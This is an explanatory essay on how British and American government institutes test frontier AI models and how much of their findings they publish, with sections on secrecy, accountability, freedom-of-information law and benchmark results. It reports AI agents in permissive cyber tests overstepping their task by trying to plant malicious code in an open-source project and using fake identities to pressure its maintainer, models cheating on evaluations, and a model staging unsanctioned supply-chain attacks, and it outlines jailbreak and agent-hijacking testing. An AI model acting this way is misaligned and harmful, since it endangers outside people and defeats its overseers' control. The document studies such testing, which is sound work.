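# Secret government testing of AI models and the public accountability of the testers

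## What government testers do, what they withhold and why

Several governments now run institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into a corporate network without human guidance. A test run before the developer releases the model is called a pre-deployment test, and the body that runs and reports on it is called the evaluator. Britain opened its institute in November 2023, and the United States set one up under a presidential order issued that year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore among the countries with similar bodies.

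Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created the British institute, told the newspaper that companies cannot be left to mark their own homework. A government evaluator that keeps its results private invites a similar complaint. The British and American institutes have published only part of what they find, and some of their reasons for withholding the rest are good. But the public then has to decide how far to trust the testers without seeing all their findings.

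### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory power. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff; HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it a further £120 million in October 2026. Companies do not have to let AISI test their models. The responsible minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025), said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that it had tested over 30 models "in voluntary collaboration" with their developers. Testing was still voluntary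 a year later, when Andy Burnham offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 its official name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, and adds that it has stopped publishing its research. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI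 Director* (2026) reports that one director lasted a few days in April 2026 and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. CAISI still had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without a statute, an administration can rename the centre, replace its head or change its duties without a vote in Congress.

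### How a test runs

Neither institute can compel a developer to take part, so each test begins with an agreement on what the evaluator will receive and on what terms. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards, related research, and testing in classified environments where necessary, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 continue under revised terms.

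In its first year, the AI Security Institute concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best then available, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Staff used the amount of computing power that went into training as a rough guide to a model's ability, but acknowledged that this could miss other systems that pose a risk.

The developer then gives the testers access to the model. Black-box access lets them only send prompts and read the responses, white-box access also lets them examine the model's internal workings, and some arrangements fall in between. Tests also differ in whether the model's safeguards, the training and filters that make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, are fully in place. Because a refusal does not show what the model could do without its safeguards, developers frequently give CAISI versions with them reduced or removed. If the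 safeguards stay on, the testers are measuring how hard it is to get past them. A model with alarming abilities may have strong safeguards, and one with modest abilities may have weak ones, so the statement that an institute "tested" a model could describe very different work.

AISI describes several kinds of task. The cheapest are automated question sets in a field such as biology. In agent tasks, the testers connect the model to software tools and give it a job with many steps, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find a string of text hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, human experts try to get dangerous help from the model or defeat its safeguards. The slowest are uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. Because the tasks themselves must be harmless, nobody can test directly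 whether a model enables mass casualties. The testers rely on proxies instead, and then have to show that the proxies are good.

A low score on any of these tasks may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Testers try to rule out the second explanation by rewording prompts, giving the model extra training for the task, or building software around it that lets it search the web and retry. Evaluators call this elicitation. AISI's staff wrote that they had a long way to go before they could claim to draw out as much ability as a determined attacker would.

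Scoring a capture-the-flag exercise is easy, since the model either finds the flag or does not. Open-ended answers are graded by human experts or by another language model using an expert's rubric. Staff calibrate the grading model's marks against human ones. Testers then need a baseline to compare the score with, such as the performance of people or earlier models. In one AISI exercise, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, the baseline was the roughly 20 hours a skilled human hacker would need.

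Time is short before a release, so AISI planned to test in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and the written report. A worrying or surprising result triggers one to two weeks of partly manual work, and a serious one can lead to several weeks of expert red teaming and human studies. The plan's weak point is that a false negative in the quick tests would prevent the deeper ones from happening. The institute listed this risk as an open scientific question. It also said the science was too young for an evaluator to certify any system as safe.

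The results go to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at the AI Security Institute (AISI), told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. AISI also shares findings with national security partners and international counterparts, according to its official factsheet. In the United States, experts from other agencies may take part in CAISI's tests and comment on them through a task force it convenes. The public usually gets some form of summary disclosure, in which the evaluator publishes its conclusions or combined figures and withholds the full record. That record would include the access agreement, the identity and version of the model, the tasks and marking rubrics, the transcripts, the scores, the evaluator's conclusions and the developer's response.

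### Reasons for secrecy

The most obvious reason to withhold parts of this record is that they would help an attacker. In May 2026 reporters from The New York Times watched four AISI experts send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced instructions for making anthrax. The newspaper agreed to leave out the chatbot's name for safety reasons. The name would show an attacker which product to target, and the transcript or the algorithm would help even more. Yet the same article reported that the red team had recently broken the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. In that case only the technique stayed private. Danger to the public is therefore a reason to hide a method for as long as it works, and sometimes to hide the model's name until the developer has fixed the fault. It is not a reason to hide the fact that a test took place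 or whether the fault was fixed.

A related argument for secrecy is that the tests draw on classified knowledge. AISI's staff design their tasks around risk models, which describe how a given ability could lead to real harm and often rely on highly sensitive information about particular attackers. This justifies keeping the risk models secret, but not concealing the fact that the institute tested for biological risks.

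Test questions also lose their value once people know them. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, said in its February 2024 policy that it kept details of its methodology confidential because revealing them would risk manipulation. A developer who had the questions could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score would then overstate or conceal what the model can do elsewhere. AISI guards against a version of this in its own work by using separate sets of tasks for elicitation and testing. An exam board can publish the syllabus, the marking scheme and last year's paper without revealing the next one. Similarly, an evaluator can protect its live questions and still disclose how many there were, what skills they measured, who set the baseline and what the model scored. AISI has already released Inspect, the software in which it writes its tests, for anyone to use.

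Another reason for withholding results is to protect trade secrets. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that had not been released. A competitor would want to know that such a model exists, what it can do and when it will go on sale, but most of this information stops being sensitive once the model launches. What else needs protecting depends on what companies share with the testers, and accounts of that differ. AISI says that its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development approaches, whereas The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created. If the newspaper is right, most of a test record consists of prompts, answers and scores that the evaluator's own staff produced. A company may dislike a bad score, but it is hard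 to see that score as a manufacturing secret.

The last reason for withholding results is the fear that companies will stop cooperating. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model's safeguards fail within an hour, and publishes this in the week of the launch. The developer might decline to supply its next model, and the government would then know nothing about it. On this view, some secrecy is justified because it preserves access, which lets testers find faults in time for someone to fix them. This argument is serious as long as testing is voluntary, but it is also the hardest to limit. The other reasons depend on what a piece of information is or what someone could do with it, while this one depends on how a company will react, so it could apply to anything embarrassing, and most of all to the worst findings. It does not justify withholding results that the company agreed in advance could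 be published. The two sides could write a publication rule into the access agreement before either knows how the model will do, setting out which results will appear, when, and who may object. If a legislature made testing compulsory, the fear of withdrawal would largely disappear.

### What it means to hold a tester to account

Publishing more would not by itself make an evaluator accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what it did, the forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences. The forum must be a specific person or body, such as a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit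 office or a journalist.

On this definition, an institute that publishes a report when it sees fit is transparent but not yet accountable, because it chooses what to say and its readers have no right to a reply. Its transparency is still useful to anyone who wants to hold it to account. The definition also helps to separate two relationships that are easy to confuse. Developers answer informally to the evaluator, which examines their models and presses for repairs, and the evaluator has to answer to somebody else.

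Narayan's written answer of October 2025 is a small example of that second relationship. A parliamentarian had asked the government to assess how compulsory pre-deployment testing would affect the risk to the public. Narayan gave the number of models that AISI had tested and said that AI capabilities were rising, but named no model and did not assess compulsory testing. Parliament is a very clear case of a forum and was able to ask, but anyone who has seen none of the test record will struggle to know what to ask next.

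Bovens thinks accountability requires some possibility of consequences, though these can be informal, such as bad publicity. The body that demands an account need not impose them itself. An audit office that exposes waste, for example, usually cannot punish anyone and leaves it to parliament to press the minister. This division helps where secrecy is unavoidable, because a small body with access to the files could do the questioning while a larger one without access applies the pressure.

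### Deep and shallow secrets

None of this works unless the forum knows that there is something to ask about. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) applies to the state a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew for private dealings. Suppose a government agency holds photographs of the abuse of detainees. The secret is shallow if the public knows that the agency is withholding photographs but not what they show, and deep if nobody outside suspects that any photographs exist. Most secrets lie between the two, and Pozen places them by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

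Pozen accepts that governments need shallow secrets but finds deep ones much harder to justify. People who know that a secret exists can demand its release, go to court, or at least discount what the government tells them, but they can do none of this about a deep secret because they don't know it exists. He also argues that there are many options between full publication and total concealment, and that officials can often make a secret shallower without revealing its contents.

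NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The names of those models are still secret, but the secret is fairly shallow because people know enough to ask which models they were and why other evaluations have produced no report. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) came closer to being a deep secret. In it, AISI's directors briefed Burnham on the growing risks of AI. The public learned of the letter because he asked the institute to publish it; if he hadn't, few people outside government would have known it existed.

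Nearly all the reasons for secrecy justify only shallow secrets. An evaluator can protect an attack method or a set of exam questions while admitting that it has them. The one real exception is when the existence of an unreleased model is commercially sensitive, and even then CAISI found that it could publish a count.

### Four questions for any tester

An outsider who wants to judge an evaluator needs to know four things about its work.

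1. **Coverage.** Which models or products did it test, and with what access?
2. **Method.** Were the tests sound?
3. **Independence.** Who could alter or suppress the findings?
4. **Consequence.** What did anyone do about them?

A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a bad answer to another. An excellent test of last year's model does little to reassure people using this year's, and a sound finding is of limited use if an official can delete it or the developer can ignore it. Secrecy also makes some of the questions harder to answer than others. An evaluator can usually say, without revealing anything an attacker could use, which released models it tested and who can block a report. It is harder to show that a test was sound, because the evidence lies partly in the tasks and transcripts that the evaluator has the best reasons to protect, so someone may have to inspect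 them on the public's behalf. Aviation regulators, drug companies and the engineers who examine foreign telecoms equipment have also tested products in private, and outsiders have had to decide whether to believe them.

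## How Britain's AI Security Institute chooses what to publish

AISI published its first test results in May 2024. Since then it has sometimes named the models it tested, sometimes given them pseudonyms or merged their scores into a general trend, and often published nothing that an outsider could connect to a particular model. The government says it aims to publish results "where possible", which leaves that judgment to the institute and its ministers.

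### From pseudonyms to names

AISI published its first results on 20 May 2024, shortly before an international AI summit in Seoul. They were headline figures from tests it had run that April on publicly available models, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The institute tested five large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It found that the models did about as well as people with PhD-level training on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions. Several could solve computer-security puzzles meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, and some gave harmful answers even when nobody tried to get past them.

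Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers could not tell which models these were, or whether the institute had received the latest versions. Replacing the models' names with colours did little to hinder attackers, because if every model is vulnerable to a basic jailbreak, an attacker does not need to know which one is Green. The pseudonyms mainly protected the companies from being compared with one another. They also prevented outsiders from asking a particular company what it had done about its result.

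Six months later the institute began naming the models it tested. It published an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. It ran both pre-deployment tests jointly with its American counterpart. Readers could now see which model the institute had tested and at what stage, and compare its findings with the developer's claims.

For eleven months after the o1 report, no entry on AISI's publications page named a model the institute had tested. During that time, it released a benchmark for AI systems that might copy themselves, a statistical method for analysing test scores and a good deal of software. Other testers could use all of this, but it gave the public no results for any product they might be using. AISI next named models on 26 November 2025, in a post about whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an unreleased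 version of Claude Opus 4.5 would act against their users' intentions.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed in December and brought together two years of testing. According to the summary by MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, the institute had tested more than 30 models and found that they were improving rapidly at offensive and defensive cyber tasks. Models now far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology. Testers could still jailbreak every model, though it took them 40 times as long as it once had. In the press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, called the report the most robust public evidence on AI progress from any government body so far.

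Combined figures like these are useful for planning national policy, which mostly requires knowing how fast the whole field is moving, but they are much less useful for judging a product. Readers can apply a finding about every model, such as the one on jailbreaks, to any particular model. But a 40-fold improvement in safeguards could reflect excellent work by one company and almost none by another, and the report's readers cannot tell which company did the work.

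AISI began naming the models it tested again in 2026. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did much better than earlier models at multi-step simulated cyber-attacks. A few weeks later it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of those simulations from start to finish, but the simulated network had no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In July AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model whose files anyone can download, and concluded that it trailed the leading American models.

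The report on GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September, best illustrates why naming the model matters. OpenAI had released Astra at the start of that month and described it in a safety document as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. AISI then reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that the real target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings may be true, because the tasks were different. But a customer who had read only OpenAI's account would have had a more favourable impression of the model, and nobody could have compared the two findings if AISI had called it Orange.

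All four of these reports are about cyber-attacks. AISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers, but no entry on its publications page links a finding of that kind to a named leading general-purpose model. The difference makes some sense, since a named model's biological weaknesses are more dangerous to publicise. But it also means the public sees the results that might matter most to it only as general trends.

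### How much is missing

When Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI had tested over 30 models, the titles on its publications page named two, fewer than one in fifteen. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the five models with colours for names and anything that developers published about AISI's tests in their own documents. It also treats all tests alike, although some may have been a few days of automated questions that nobody thought worth writing up.

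By 26 October 2026 there were six such titles. Including the short summaries, the page identified twelve tested models. That is an improvement, but outsiders cannot tell what share of all tested models it represents, because the last total AISI gave, in December 2025, was still "more than 30", and the institute will have tested others since.

In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI was testing or could access, because of commercial and security sensitivities.

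This answer withheld much more than test results. The question named companies and asked about coverage, not methods, scores or weaknesses, so neither of the minister's reasons fits it well once the models are on sale. The government also applies the policy inconsistently. In September 2026, when newspapers reported that AISI had missed out on an Anthropic model, a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release "only last week". Ministers will discuss access when it helps their case, so a refusal is not evidence that disclosure would do harm.

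### What a reader can infer from silence

If AISI tests a model and publishes nothing about it, whether that should worry anyone depends on how the institute treats good and bad results. The following example and its figures are invented and do not describe AISI.

An imaginary institute tests 100 models, of which 20 have alarming results and 80 have benign ones. It publishes 60% of the benign results (48 reports) and 20% of the alarming ones (4 reports). Of the 48 models without a report, 32 had benign results and 16 had alarming ones. Before any reports come out, a reader should estimate a 20% chance that a given model had alarming results. If the model then gets no report, that chance rises to 16 in 48, or one third. The published reports are misleadingly reassuring, since only 4 of the 52, or about 8%, are alarming.

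The general formula follows from the same counting. Let *p* be the share of all results that are alarming, *a* the share of alarming results that the institute publishes, and *b* the share of benign results that it publishes. The chance that an unpublished result is alarming is then

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)].

With the figures above, this is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or one third. The result would be very different under other publishing habits, even if the share of alarming results stayed at 20%.

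| Benign results published | Alarming results published | Chance that an unpublished result is alarming |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 80% |
| 60% | 20% | 33% |
| 52% | 52% | 20% |
| 20% | 60% | 11% |

Silence is therefore a bad sign if the institute publishes alarming results less often than reassuring ones, and a good sign if it publishes them more often. If it publishes both at the same rate, readers can learn nothing about the results from its silence. Readers who don't know these rates can't tell which row applies.

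Careful study of the published reports would not help much either. Our reader might count 52 reports, 4 of them alarming, and learn that the institute had tested 100 models. But a different institute, for which only about 8% of results were alarming and which was equally likely to publish good and bad results, would produce the same 52 reports, so the reader could not tell the two apart from the public record. An unpublished result has an 8% chance of being alarming at that institute and a 33% chance at the original one.

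Refusing to say which models were tested makes matters worse. Suppose that companies released 200 models, that the imaginary institute tested half of them, and that the untested half would have done equally badly. A reader now sees 148 models with no report, 100 that the institute never tested and 48 whose results it withheld. Of those 148, 36 are dangerous, or about 24%. A missing report now gives almost no warning of danger, because most models without one were never tested.

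AISI has published bad news, including that every model it tested could be jailbroken, that Astra attacked targets without permission and, as described below, that its own tests got out of hand. An institute that wants attention and funding may even have a reason to favour alarming findings. Delays also make it hard to infer much from a missing report. Astra went more than three weeks after its launch without a named AISI report, and any conclusion drawn from that gap would have been premature.

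AISI could remove most of this uncertainty without naming any more models by reporting how many of its tests crossed a level of concern it had set in advance, and how many of those it had published. A publication rule would be even better, because readers would then know what it meant when AISI published nothing in a given case.

### Asking for the records

Anyone can request those numbers under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which covers information held by British public authorities and normally requires a reply within 20 working days. AISI is part of a government department, which handles requests to it. For most of AISI's existence, this was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government divided up that department's functions and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's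 *Machinery of Government changes*. The move also appears on AISI's official government page, but in late November the institute's own website still listed the old department.

The Act lets a department refuse requests on certain grounds, called exemptions. Some are absolute, so when they apply the department need not consider whether release would serve the public. The rest are qualified, which means the department must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it is stronger than the public interest in releasing it. Six exemptions could plausibly apply to AISI's tests.

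| Section | What it protects | Absolute or qualified | What it might cover at AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22A | Continuing research that someone intends to publish, if early release would cause harm | Qualified | Results that AISI is still writing up |
| 23 | Information from or about listed security bodies, such as MI5 and GCHQ | Absolute | Accounts of how real attackers work |
| 24 | Information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Qualified | Techniques for defeating safeguards |
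| 36 | Frank advice and the effective conduct of public affairs | Qualified, except for Parliament's own records | Internal debate about whether to publish |
| 41 | Information obtained from others, if they could sue successfully over its release | Absolute | Technical details that a developer supplied |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Qualified | Launch plans, or a damaging score |

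Section 23 is the hardest exemption to overcome. It covers any information that relates to a listed body, however harmless. GCHQ is listed, and it includes the National Cyber Security Centre, with which AISI shares some of its work. Section 24 covers a wider range of subjects but requires weighing the interests for and against release. For either section, a minister can sign a certificate that is conclusive proof that the exemption applies, and a requester can challenge the certificate only before a tribunal. For a government department to use section 36, a minister must give a reasonable opinion that release would cause harm.

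Section 41 covers only information that the department obtained from somebody else. That includes a developer's description of its model, but generally not a score that AISI's staff worked out themselves. To withhold a score, the department would probably have to rely on section 43, which would require it to weigh the public interest. There is some room to argue for disclosure even of information that came from a developer, because English courts recognise a public-interest defence to a claim for breach of confidence.

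If someone requested a list of the released models that AISI tested in 2025, without scores or methods, section 22A would be a poor fit for any tests that AISI never meant to write up. Section 43 would be hard to sustain for products already on the market, and the government's willingness to name Astra would weaken a claim under section 24. The department's best argument, under section 36 or section 43, might be that companies would stop cooperating. It would very likely succeed, however, in refusing a request for the transcripts of a biological test.

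A department can also decline to confirm or deny that it holds the information if confirming it would reveal something exempt. A requester who receives an ordinary refusal learns that a record exists, which makes the secret shallow in Pozen's terms. A refusal to confirm or deny makes the secret deeper, because the requester does not learn whether there is a record.

A requester who is refused normally asks the department to review its decision and then complains to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator. The Commissioner can require the department to hand over the disputed material and can order its release. Either side may appeal to a tribunal. In some cases a cabinet minister can override the Commissioner's order, although a 2015 Supreme Court ruling made that power much harder to use. This procedure lets an outsider see the test record, which few members of the public can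 expect to do. But the Commissioner decides only whether the law allows the department to withhold a document, and nobody in the process assesses the quality of the tests it describes.

### Ministers and the institute

The move to the Cabinet Office put AISI closer to the prime minister but also raised sharper questions about its independence. The same department now leads on AI strategy and on getting the civil service to use more AI, and it houses an AI Taskforce meant to use the technology to boost growth. On 23 September 2026 Leung became both AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Policymakers clearly benefit from the advice of someone who understands the test results, but the risk is that a finding that embarrasses the policy has to pass through people responsible for it. The appointment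 is not evidence that anybody has changed or blocked a report, but outsiders have no way to check whether anybody has.

AISI's letter to Burnham shows one way a decision to publish can be made. The directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote it on 29 November 2026. Burnham used it before a parliamentary committee the next day, and his office put it online that afternoon. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors' view in the letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The directors also thought, though they were highly uncertain, that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to control it.

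The government published this frank and alarming judgement within a day, but it also supported Burnham's argument. In the same appearance he called for an international agreement on AI, which he hoped to secure during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. A letter that made his policy look inadequate would be a harder test of AISI's independence, because he would have much less reason to release it.

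### When AISI's own tests went wrong

In late July 2026 AISI had to decide what to publish about itself. According to its *Incident Report*, it was running cyber tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off and access to the open internet. Some of the AI agents went beyond their task and targeted real people and organisations. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of this and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. Neither model was on sale in the form AISI was testing.

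The attempts failed and AISI knew of no harm to anyone, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The paper reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 runs of two challenges. Dunton writes that agents targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The two figures may be consistent, since not all 19 instances involved a real target and one run could contain several instances, but a reader who saw only the lower figure would underestimate what happened.

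AISI was fairly critical of itself. It disclosed the incident within about nine days of the last test and named both models. It admitted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and that mistakes in the set-up had led some agents to believe wrongly that the task had no permitted solution. It did not blame those mistakes for all the misbehaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed. In October it published an update on its security and then a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

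The disclosure also reveals a weakness in AISI's testing. On 21 July, a week before the incident came to light, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so it knew that models looked for routes the testers had not intended. Yet it gave agents access to the open internet without active monitoring, which it later acknowledged, to its credit, would have caught the problem sooner. This bears directly on whether its methods were sound, and outsiders could not have discovered it if AISI had published only a table of scores.

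This should raise our confidence in AISI's other reports somewhat, because an institute mainly concerned with its reputation could have published a vaguer account. But the agents had approached at least one person outside government, who could have gone public at any time, so staying silent would have been a serious risk for AISI. An ordinary test result has no such witness, so the incident is better evidence that AISI will admit a mistake others might discover than that it will publish an awkward finding nobody else knows about. AISI also wrote the incident report and both of the October posts itself, so the public is relying on its account of what went wrong and how well it has fixed it.

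### The models AISI did not receive

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, without giving AISI access beforehand. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. American organisations did get access. British officials told the Financial Times, which broke the story, that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

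The opposition politician Ed Davey raised the report with Burnham in the House of Commons. The prime minister agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help reduce them. In the reply that LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes, he did not explain the missing model.

Parliament's Business and Trade Committee had more success, obtaining both confirmation and an explanation. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, and acknowledged that AISI had not had access to the model. He said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. He stressed that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its relationships with companies let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted by Mint. In January a minister had refused to say which companies gave AISI early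 access, but de Zoete discussed two companies by name. The change may owe less to the committee than to the Financial Times, whose reporting had shown the committee what to ask and left AISI with little to protect.

The explanation soon looked incomplete. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two new GPT-6 models. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior official justified the request to Politico by saying that these were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The official added that Washington wanted to make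 sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

It is not certain that this request caused the loss of Mythos 5.1. Mint reported that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, but neither company had confirmed the story to ITPro. Anthropic's launch announcement promised to work with the US government to widen access to international partners as soon as possible, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* on the Greek news site enikos.gr. AISI's testing of Astra is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the policy covers every new model, unless American testers had finished with Astra before AISI began.

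As reported, the request would delay British testing but not forbid it. A delay can do a lot of damage because the time for testing before a release is already short. If the American tests take up most of that time, AISI may have time only for quick automated checks, or may have to test after the launch. It can still publish a good report then, as it did in May 2024, but any dangerous fault it finds will already be in a product people are using.

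## How the American testing centre stopped publishing

If the US government tests American models before anyone abroad sees them, its testers will for a while be the only people outside the companies who know what those models can do. CAISI is the main civilian body that does this testing. It has published detailed reports, mostly on Chinese models. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing, but two more reports came out the following month. Much of what the public knows about the change comes from anonymous officials.

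### Reports that readers could argue with

CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

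NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on the American models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

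Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Readers could check this because CAISI published the scores. It listed many of them again in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
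|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
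| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

Lutnick was right about hacking, where V3.1 was at least 30 points behind the best American model, but on MMLU-Pro the gap was about one point. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the table that anyone can download, on six of the eight tests. A business choosing between downloadable models could reasonably reach a different conclusion than Lutnick did.

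CAISI's own wording can be checked in the same way. In its December report, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The two models tied on Cybench, but Kimi was almost 14 points ahead on CVE-Bench. CAISI's September claim that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones was based on a comparison with only one American model, which was 35% cheaper on average.

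The third report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, contains a dispute about method. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. In its evaluation of 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI used several tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose tasks were not public, which a developer is less likely to have trained on. CAISI stated that it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, anticipating the charge that it had picked tests on which DeepSeek did badly. Committing beforehand is the right answer to that charge, but readers have to take CAISI's word that it did so.

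To turn many scores into one, CAISI borrowed a method from exam statistics called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. Here the candidates are AI models. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted the abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

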